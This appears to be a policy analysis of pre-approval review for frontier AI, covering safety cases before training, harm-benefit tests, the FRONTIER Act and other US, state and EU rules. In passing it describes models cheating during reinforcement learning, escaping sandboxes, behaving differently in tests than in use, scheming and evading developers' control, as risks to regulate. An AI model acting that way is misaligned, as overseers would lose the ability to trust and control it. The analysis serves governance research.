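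### The argument for review before training

A rejected drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, but a trained model can be stolen. Salvador points out that a thief who obtains the weights is in the same position as a developer who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A review held only before release comes too late to prevent the theft, and it also misses harm from internal use.

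Another reason for requiring approval comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model can learn to cheat at this stage, and if it can operate software, it may do damage while it is still learning. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability.

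卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial press, describes how the review would work. The documentation covers the training, the sandbox (a sealed computing environment that limits what the model can reach) and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, later undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause all affected runs.

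The people who write applications usually want approval, and the dissenting report addresses this weakness. The vetoes let one reviewer with doubts stop a run that the others support. However, all of these people work for the company and share its interest in finishing the model. An outside authority would not have that interest, but it would know less about the systems. OpenAI's plan gives auditors enough access to check the case, which helps only if they can act when the case is poor.

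The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider process in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to outside customers. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by then.

These plans extend the safety case, which researchers developed largely with deployment in mind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the safety case to deployment in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader formula, under which developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and development includes training. For a training run, the context is the data centre and its sandbox.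 The developer would have to argue that the model won't escape, that nobody will steal it and that staff will notice trouble in time, but would not yet have to show that the model is safe for millions of customers.

### What evidence can exist before the model does

The evidence depends on how far training has gone.

| Decision | What reviewers could examine | What they would still have to forecast |
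|---|---|---|
| Start the first training run | Results from earlier and smaller models; the design, data and computing plan; site security | Almost all of the new model's abilities and benefits |
| Start or continue reinforcement learning | Tests of the partly trained model; the training tasks; attempts to break out of the sandbox | What the model will learn next |
| Release the model | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards; records of internal use | How people will use and modify it, and what good it will do |

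For the first decision, the best quantitative evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's error in predicting text to the computation and data used in training. If each tenfold increase in computation across several small runs reduces the error by about the same proportion, the developer can extrapolate to a run ten times larger. But reviewers need to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, which they cannot determine directly from the error. Salvador acknowledges that researchers can convert predicted error into predicted performance on some tests, but may still miss abilities that appear suddenly. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or a product of how they measure performance.

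A case for training can partly avoid this problem by relying on containment. If the sandbox and security would hold against a much more capable model than the developer expects, an error in the forecast does less harm. The case then depends on the safeguards' margin of safety, which engineers can test by attacking them with the strongest existing models. These tests can't rule out an attack that only the new model would find.

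Little of this evidence concerns benefits. Before the first training run, a developer could offer sales forecasts and examples of what earlier models did for their users, but it would be hard for anyone to say how much more good the new model would do.

### The case for approval, premise by premise

Put together, the arguments for compulsory approval rest on six premises:

1. Some frontier models could cause catastrophic harm.
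2. Developers will accept more of this risk than the public should, because competitors press them to hurry and other people would suffer much of the harm.
3. Some of the harm is irreversible, so lawsuits and recalls would come too late.
4. Reviewers can tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones well enough before the decision.
5. The authority can find the projects that need approval and stop those that lack it.
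6. The harm prevented is greater than the cost of delays, mistaken refusals and weaker competition.

The first three premises support acting in advance, but they would equally support compulsory insurance, security rules or a ban. The case for approval also needs the fourth premise, that reviewers can tell safe models from dangerous ones. If they can't, they will refuse or approve nearly everything, and review will add little to a ban or to having no rule.

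The sixth premise is itself a harm-benefit comparison, of the whole system instead of a single model. A simplified version shows how much depends on the quality of the tests:

Value of review = (chance of danger × share of dangerous models caught × harm avoided) − (chance of safety × share of safe models blocked × benefit lost) − cost of delay

Suppose one model in a hundred would cause 1,000 units of harm, and the rest would each bring 20 units of benefit. A review catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones, and the delay from each review loses 2 units. On average, the review prevents 8 units of harm per model but loses 1.98 units by blocking safe models and 2 through delay, a net gain of about 4 units. If it catches only 20% of the dangerous models, it prevents only 2 units of harm per model and does more harm than good. It must catch about 40% to break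 even. If only one model in a thousand is dangerous, even a review that catches 80% of them has a net loss of about 3 units per model.

Nobody knows the real figures. The formula also leaves out the effect Carpenter and Ezell stress, that companies may build safer products because they expect a review. This could make a review worthwhile even if it rarely finds a problem.

### Can reviewers define and measure what they approve?

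A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can keep changing an AI model. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators learn from experience only by combining data from many cases of the same product. Thousands of patients take the same drug, but regulators may learn little about the next version of a model from an incident with the current one.

Supporters respond by proposing a computing threshold, which applies the rules to individual training runs. This works better for approval before training than for approval before release, since most later modifications need far less computation. The threshold also becomes less effective over time. Salvador notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A fixed threshold will therefore miss models that would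 once have been at the frontier, while lowering it will bring in many more applicants.

A threshold based on capability would avoid some of this, if developers could agree on a measure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have suggested that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They would prefer to start with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. A review triggered by this measure would depend heavily on figures the applicant supplies.

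Deep uncertainty about the harms threatens the fourth premise more directly, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Carpenter and Ezell compare deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Testers look for failures they have already imagined. A model might also behave well in tests but differently in use.

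A regulator can require precautions without knowing the probability of an accident. For example, it can require developers to make model weights hard to steal even if nobody can estimate the chance of theft. Where precautions aren't enough, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If no available test can show whether a model is safe, the regulator has to refuse approval when the developer must prove safety, and grant it when the regulator must prove danger. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world, so a legislature can't justify its choice by pointing to the worst case. It has to decide whether it would rather risk refusing a safe model or approving a dangerous one, and state that choice in the rule.

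### Can an authority control risks beyond the applicant?

Much of the danger may arise outside the company that applies for approval. Other businesses build products on a model and may remove its safeguards. They often know less about the model than its developer does and have fewer resources to test it. When a drug goes on sale, doctors and pharmacists still control who takes it, and Carpenter and Ezell find that comparable professions and institutions for AI are only beginning to develop. A regulator could require large deployers to apply too, or approve a model only for customers whom the developer has vetted. Neither measure does much once anyone can download the weights, so the case for approval is strongest before the weights are released.

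Enforcement is difficult even in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. An AI developer could also submit misleading results or quietly use an unapproved model inside the company. Salvador expects enforcement to remain hard and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

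Belfield is more hopeful because large training runs need so much equipment. Inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be working on an undeclared run. Inspectors would learn that the chip was busy, but not what it was computing. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computation or across many sites. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for the largest runs today but may become less so.

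### Delay, large firms and foreign rivals

If approval delays a useful model, people go without its benefits in the meantime. Sexton observes that companies release frontier models every few months, while the FDA can take years to act. Supporters of review reply that developers already test their models, so the extra work may be modest. Belfield makes this point about risk assessments before training, which companies prepare as part of their own planning. Carpenter and Ezell write that in drug regulation, most of the cost comes from the required experiments and little from the agency's decision.

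These replies suggest that delay could be short, but they don't show that it would be. Staff shortages, repeated requests for information and lawsuits could all extend it. A deadline would help, though an overworked agency might meet it by approving applications it hadn't read properly. How much delay matters also depends on the model. Waiting a few months for a slightly better writing assistant does little harm, but the same delay could lead to deaths if the model would find treatments faster. Reviewers can account for this difference only if the rule lets them consider benefits.

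Approval may also protect dominant companies, because a large firm can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new one can't. Salvador repeats a suggestion from Anderljung and colleagues that governments subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs. A high computing threshold would exempt most of these organisations anyway. Still, Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with only a few firms, since an agency can watch them more easily. An agency whose job is easier with fewer firms has little reason to help new ones enter the industry, so the law would have to give it a reason.

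One objection to requiring approval is that a developer abroad might carry on while a domestic one waits. This objection is stronger for AI than for drugs, because an unsafe drug sold in another country mostly harms people there, while a dangerous model can cause harm anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell offer a partly encouraging precedent. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but it became stricter instead of dragging American standards down. However, governments see AI as a source of military power more than they did medicines. Belfield would allow advanced chips to be exported only to countries that join an international system, which gives the rules some force as long as a few countries control the supply.

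Review before training could also help a government worried about rivals. If it makes the developer secure its weights, it may prevent a foreign state from stealing the model. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies continue developing AI without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. Its proposal doesn't specify how to enforce the standards, and whether they would protect careful developers largely depends on enforcement.

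### Would US law allow it?

American courts applying the First Amendment are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government controls on speech before publication. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that a licensing scheme could still survive a First Amendment challenge. They think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has never ruled on these questions.

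If the First Amendment does apply, Mark and Scher would treat approval as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A court might also ask whether the rule targets the content of speech, as a test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon probably does. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and they expect national security to help it meet that standard.

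The fourth safeguard could weaken one of approval's main advantages, that a missing analysis counts against the applicant. If the government has to justify a refusal in court, officials may hesitate to refuse an application for being vague. A law could reduce this problem by listing exactly what an application must contain, so that officials have a clear standard for returning incomplete ones.

Mark and Scher see a larger obstacle in administrative law. Congress would need to pass a new statute, and the agency's rulemaking procedures may then be too slow to keep up with the technology. Approval is still possible, but a broad instruction to approve models whose benefits justify their harms may be harder to defend than a list of specific tests, because it leaves officials more discretion.

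### Weighing benefits or capping risk

Despite their frequent comparisons with the FDA, which weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, most of these proposals ask only about danger.

| Proposal | What the reviewer must decide | Are benefits part of the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2023 | Whether risks and benefits balance | Yes |
| Salvador | Whether the developer has met each safety requirement | No |
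| Belfield | Whether the risks are low enough | No |
| Sexton | Whether the model is safe to release | No |
| OpenAI's guidelines for training | Whether the safety case is convincing | No |

There are good reasons to cap risk. A patient who takes a dangerous drug hopes to gain from it, but many of the people an AI disaster would harm will have gained little from the model and never agreed to the risk. Companies can also exaggerate benefits, which are even harder to check than dangers. If customers will pay for a model, that is some evidence that it is useful, so officials may not need to judge its usefulness themselves.

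But a cap above zero already includes a judgement about benefits. A legislature that allows a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe must think that frontier models are worth that much risk. Making this judgement once for all models saves time, but it produces odd results if their benefits differ. Suppose one model carries a one-in-20,000 risk and barely improves on its predecessor, while another carries a one-in-8,000 risk and would greatly speed up the search for new antibiotics. The cap admits the first and excludes the second without anyone comparing their benefits, though that may still be the right outcome.

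Risk can also accumulate under a cap on each model. If 20 models each carry an independent one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about one in 500. Each model passes, and no reviewer has to ask whether the twentieth offers enough benefit to justify its added risk. A limit on total risk would address this, but someone would then have to decide which developers may use the allowance.

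A legislature could combine the methods by setting a firm limit on catastrophic risk and weighing harms against benefits for models below that limit. British reviewers of animal experiments similarly refuse certain projects whatever the benefit and weigh the rest. Under a combined system for AI, a promised cure could not justify an extreme danger, and reviewers could still reject a moderately risky model that offers almost nothing new. This would also be the slowest option and demand the most from applicants.

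Both methods depend on whose harms count. Salvador's argument concerns the public, who would bear risks that developers profit from. Some philosophers would add the AI system itself. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch proposes licences for companies whose work might create an AI system with a realistic possibility of sentience, meaning the capacity for experiences such as pain. To get a licence, a company would have to accept a code of good practice. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas argue in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) that organisations should try to build conscious AI only if doing so would contribute significantly to aims such as understanding consciousness and preventing mistreatment, and only if they have effective ways to minimise the system's suffering. This is close to the test for animal experiments. Salvador's training application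 has no question that would alert reviewers to harm to the AI system.

### What the choice means for the review form

Under a cap, the form should state the limit and require evidence that the project stays within it, including how uncertain the estimates are, which safeguards they depend on and what changes would invalidate them. It needs no section on benefits. The legislature should record the reasons for the limit, since applicants can't be expected to supply them.

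If reviewers must weigh benefits, they need to know who would gain, how much, how soon and with what probability. The developer should compare the new model with those already available, because people keep the benefits of existing models whatever the reviewers decide. It should also estimate how much benefit would remain if it restricted access, and what people would lose if the model were delayed. Many of these answers would be little more than guesses before training, so it may make sense to cap risk then and weigh benefits before release.

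Problems are most likely when the rule uses a phrase such as "acceptably safe" or "safe enough" without saying whether reviewers should weigh benefits. Buhl and colleagues treat "safe enough" as equivalent to posing no unacceptable risk, and a reviewer may well find a risk more acceptable when the model seems useful. If the form asks only about safety, that reviewer will still weigh benefits, but will rely on impressions from the company's publicity. The legislature can prevent this by stating in the rule whether benefits count. The agency can then ask for evidence of benefits or tell its reviewers to disregard them.

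## What AI laws, bills and official templates require to be analysed

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9925), would have outside organisations judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are strong enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But its lists of what developers must report include nothing about benefits. Most other AI laws and bills leave benefits out of the decision altogether.

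### The test in the FRONTIER Act

Section 2(1) of the bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as levels that ensure a frontier model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This is in effect a comparison of expected values. It applies to models that a company uses internally as well as to those it releases.

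The bill defines the harms narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help, of a kind that isn't publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

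The bill does not define benefits. It leaves open whether the developer's own profit counts, how many years of benefit to include, and whether a gain to foreign customers counts as much as a gain to Americans. A verifier could therefore count every hour that customers save with the model, but only the harms that fit the bill's definition of harm. If criminals used the model in a hundred separate frauds of $20 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion, and none of that loss would count under the test.

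The test also doesn't require the developer to make the risk as low as it reasonably can. A model might have $2 billion in benefits and an expected catastrophic loss of $1.5 billion. A $10 million safeguard would cut the expected loss to $500 million, but the model passes without it. The verifier has to recommend only the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" the acceptable level, so it doesn't have to mention the safeguard. Under the US rules for research on people, by contrast, researchers must minimise the risks before a board compares the remaining risks with the benefits.

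### What developers would have to report

Section 4(a) requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The framework must cover nine topics:

- its use of widely accepted standards and practices
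- the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk
- its assessment of each model against those thresholds
- its review of the results when it decides whether to release a model or use it internally
- outside assessment of the risks and safeguards
- updates to the framework
- the security of model weights
- its response to safety incidents
- internal governance

Under the fourth topic, which concerns the decision itself, the developer has to explain only how it reviews the results of its risk assessment and mitigation. An analysis of benefits would fit naturally here, but a company could comply fully without giving a reason to release the model.

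Under section 4(d), a developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, any restrictions on its use, and the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. The closest item to a benefit is the model's "intended utilization". An answer such as "help with writing, research and software" would probably satisfy this requirement, though a verifier could not learn from it how many people would benefit or by how much. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, describes the report as covering the model's capabilities, but section 4(d) does not list those separately either.

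A developer may not knowingly mislead readers about any subject the transparency report must cover. Benefits are not among those subjects, so this ban probably does not cover a wildly optimistic forecast of medical breakthroughs, unless the forecast also misrepresents the model's intended use.

The other required documents don't supply the missing analysis either. Large developers must send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must also hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own framework, but this check won't flag an analysis that the framework doesn't include. And no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials don't have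 to approve the model.

The omission probably arose because the lists in section 4 closely follow California's frontier AI law of 2025, which requires developers to disclose their risk management but doesn't require anyone to weigh benefits. The FRONTIER Act combines that kind of disclosure with a system of independent verification, and the comparison of benefits with risk is part of the verification system.

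### Who would weigh the benefits

Independent verification organisations, licensed by the Department of Commerce, would apply the test, which Rep. Trahan's office calls the "benchmark" for their assessments. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire one. A company with $4 billion in revenue would have to publish a framework, but no verifier would have to assess whether its models' benefits outweighed their risks.

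A verifier must report at least every six months. Section 5(f) requires a detailed assessment of whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards ensure acceptable mitigation. The verifier can't judge what is acceptable without some view of the benefits, but the section does not explicitly require it to state that view.

Two provisions support the argument that the bill implicitly requires a written analysis of benefits. The developer must give the verifier all information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment, which could include forecasts of how customers will use a model. The lead assessor must also certify that the report omits no material information, and benefits seem material because the assessment compares them with risks. A verifier could still comply with one sentence saying that the model has great commercial value and its risks appear low. The bill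 therefore requires an analysis of benefits in the sense that the judgement depends on one, but it only arguably requires that analysis in writing.

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would be in charge of the system, could demand it by regulation. The most direct route is section 3(c)(3), under which the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments. Regulations could also require additional material in the verifier's report (section 5(f)(2)(G)) and in the developer's reply (section 5(g)(3)(D)). The rules for frameworks must cover the nine topics "at a minimum", so they could add a tenth. The Under Secretary may also prescribe the format of reports.

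The Under Secretary could also require benefit analysis when licensing verifiers. Applicants must submit a plan with the measures and methods they will use, and the Under Secretary may grant a licence only if every element is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. A plan that includes tests for dangerous capabilities but no method for estimating benefits could fail that requirement. However, the expert panels that would advise on licences each cover one or more catastrophic risks, and they don't have to include an economist or a doctor who could judge whether a claimed benefit is plausible.

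A developer that didn't want to supply such estimates could object that Congress had not listed them and that the sponsors describe the rulemaking power as "narrow". The Under Secretary would have a good reply, because the definition requires the comparison. An agency can add the estimates to the list of contents without a new statute.

### The break-even calculation

The effect of a missing benefit figure is easiest to see with invented numbers. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of a known size, the test tolerates any probability below a break-even point:

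Break-even probability = expected benefit ÷ size of the loss

Suppose a model is expected to bring $2 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%. If the verifier puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes.

If the benefit were $500 million and nothing else changed, the break-even probability would fall to 0.05% and the model would fail. At $20 billion, the break-even probability would be 2%, and the model would pass even if it were ten times as dangerous. If the benefit is missing, the verifier knows only that the expected loss is $1 billion and has no evidence about the model's benefits on which to base a verdict. A verifier who treated the blank as zero would fail every model with any catastrophic risk, while one who assumed that a popular product must be worth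 more than $1 billion would pass this one.

How strong the safeguards need to be also depends on the benefit figure, so a risk assessment alone can't settle it. Suppose that without safeguards the chance of catastrophe is 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion. Safeguards must reduce that chance by 80% if the benefit is $2 billion, and by 95% if it is $500 million. If the benefit is $20 billion, the model passes without safeguards.

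Even a developer that supplies a figure has a lot of freedom in choosing it. The definition doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only what it adds to existing models' benefits. If customers would get $1.7 billion of the $2 billion from a model already on the market, the new model adds only $300 million, and the break-even probability falls to 0.03%. The definition also doesn't fix a period, so a verifier who compared three years of benefits with one year of risk would triple the probability the test allows.

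By this arithmetic, a smaller catastrophe can pass even if it is certain to happen. A $2 billion benefit outweighs a certain loss of $1.1 billion. It also outweighs the deaths of 60 people if the verifier values each life at $13 million, for a total of $780 million. Few members of Congress would knowingly vote for either result. A verifier might avoid both by giving deaths extra weight, but the bill does not provide for this, and a firm limit on catastrophic risk would be more reliable.

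A rough estimate of benefits can decide some cases even when the estimate of risk is very poor. If experts can say only that the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe lies between 0.01% and 1%, the expected loss lies between $100 million and $10 billion. A benefit of $2 billion falls inside that range, so the comparison is inconclusive. But a model that adds only $50 million in benefits fails even at the lowest estimate of risk, and one that adds $30 billion passes even at the highest. A minor upgrade to an existing product may be one of the cases that a benefit estimate can decide, and a form that covers only danger would not reveal this.

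### What happens if a model fails

The test resembles the ones that review boards apply before an experiment, but the bill does not require prior approval, so a developer can release a model without waiting for a verifier's favourable report. If a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. The developer must send a summary to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report.

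Developers face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, withholding access, neglecting reports or misrepresenting material facts. Section 5 contains no penalty for failing the test. Regulations may set out when corrective action is mandatory, so the Under Secretary might be able to require it after a failed test. Under the text alone, a developer could admit that its model's risks outweigh its benefits and keep selling the model.

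The government could stop the model only under section 8, which drops benefits from the decision. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The written finding must include the facts and main reasons, but it need not include an estimate of what users would lose. An order can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could halt a general release while letting vetted laboratories keep access. The Secretary does not have to compare a partial restriction like this with a complete suspension.

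A verifier's view of the benefits could still affect whether the Secretary is told about a danger. The verifier must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it "fails to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Both conditions must hold. If a verifier accepted a developer's inflated claim of $50 billion in benefits and concluded that these outweighed an imminent danger, it would have no duty to refer the model, though the Secretary could still act on information from elsewhere.

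Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more tools to close gaps in safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The definition of an imminent risk might be wider than this criticism assumes. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a model that poses a foreseeable and material risk today arguably poses a present one, even if the disaster is years away. On that reading, the Secretary could act much earlier, but the word "imminent" would have almost no effect. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would also have to defend the order there with adequate evidence.

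States would have little room to add what the bill leaves out. Section 9 would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside verification and incident reporting. The ban specifically covers rules related to catastrophic risk that make approval a condition of training or release, so a state could not use such a rule to require its own harm-benefit review.

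### Where the bill stands

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office already lists acceptable mitigation as a defined term in an earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte released the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026 and later split it into 11 bills. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day, with no further action by early September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

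As of 1 December, Trahan might go ahead with her rewrite without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also change the treatment of state law by letting state laws more protective than the federal one survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state might then be able to require an analysis of benefits, or approval before release, if it could show that this protected people better.

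Trahan published a summary of the changes on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. The wording of section 2(1), and the lists that do not match it, may therefore change. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

### The June 2026 executive order

The federal arrangement in force has much narrower aims. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Agencies develop a classified way to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are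 capable enough to be "covered". Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, which is meant to begin with "trusted partners" rather than the general public.

The order rules out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Even the longer period wouldn't have given testers a veto.

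The framework covers models based only on their cyber capability, so it would exclude one that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. It also doesn't require developers to estimate each model's benefits. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", which is a judgement about the benefits of AI as a whole. Officials have no reason to repeat that judgement for each model, since they aren't deciding whether to allow its release.

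The trusted-partner stage puts a narrower release before a general one. If the partners are hospitals and power companies, they can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have it. But the order sets up this sequence for covered models in general, without requiring a developer to work out whether its model should ever be released beyond the partners.

### Other proposals in Washington

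The bills competing with the FRONTIER Act mostly focus on danger. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan reported that the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

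That duty might bring benefits into the decision indirectly. In American negligence law, courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, and the burden of restricting a model includes the good that people can no longer do with it. If the senators kept that approach, a developer could defend a release by showing that a stricter safeguard would have ruined a useful product. The developer would then have a reason to record the comparison beforehand, though officials might not see it until a lawsuit. A stricter definition of the duty could exclude this defence.

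Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, allows blocking only for foreseeable and imminent dangers above fixed levels of damage or injury. It would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and release reports on new models, according to Baker Botts. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly and report any imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay these evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. Neither account mentions an analysis of benefits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In early November it was still a private draft.

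The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to hand over code, training data, model weights and details of the model's design on request, so that the Department of Energy could run its own tests. Biometric Update reports that these tests would cover loss of control, weapons, critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", along with serious damage to civil liberties and competition. The bill covers a wider set of harms than the FRONTIER Act, and the government would depend less on the developer's account of them. But weights and code are little help in estimating benefits, because officials would need to know who was going to use the model and what those people would otherwise use.

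The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying. An emergency power has to work quickly, so there is a fair case for not requiring a long study of benefits. Officials might still want to know whether a hospital depends on the system, and a developer could prepare that information in advance.

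Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework comes closest to pre-approval review because it would require federal approval before release. Executives would also have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. But Broadband Breakfast's coverage mentions no requirement to show that a system is useful. The framework does not define "AI company", so it isn't yet clear who would have to apply.

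WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to permanently ban developing or deploying "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Officials would not weigh harms and benefits case by case, because the ban would apply whatever a system's benefits. They would still need a test for whether a system falls within the definition.

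### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also explain how they review those assessments and their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company makes that decision, and the law doesn't require it to publish an argument that the benefits justify the risks or let state officials refuse a release.

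Leaving out benefits is less of a contradiction in a disclosure law than in the FRONTIER Act, because California doesn't require anyone to find that benefits outweigh risks. But readers who want to judge a release for themselves can learn from the disclosures only what a developer thinks might go wrong, and have to get its account of the benefits from its advertising.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company might have defended a risk as reasonable by citing the model's benefits, even though the bill didn't require it to analyse them. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The amendments made the law easier to comply with, but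 they also removed the provision most likely to lead to an argument about whether a particular release was justified.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had passed its own frontier safety bill by the time the federal discussion draft appeared in June. Rep. Trahan's office describes this law, SB 315, as closely related to the California and New York laws, and says the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override all three.

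### The European model report

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These developers can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements by other means.

Under the code, the developer must decide whether the risks are acceptable. It sets its own criteria for each systemic risk, usually capability levels, then assesses the model and allows a margin for error. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and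 harmful manipulation.

The developer records this decision in a model report for the European AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the developer reached the decision. A statement that users reported no serious problems would not meet any of these requirements.

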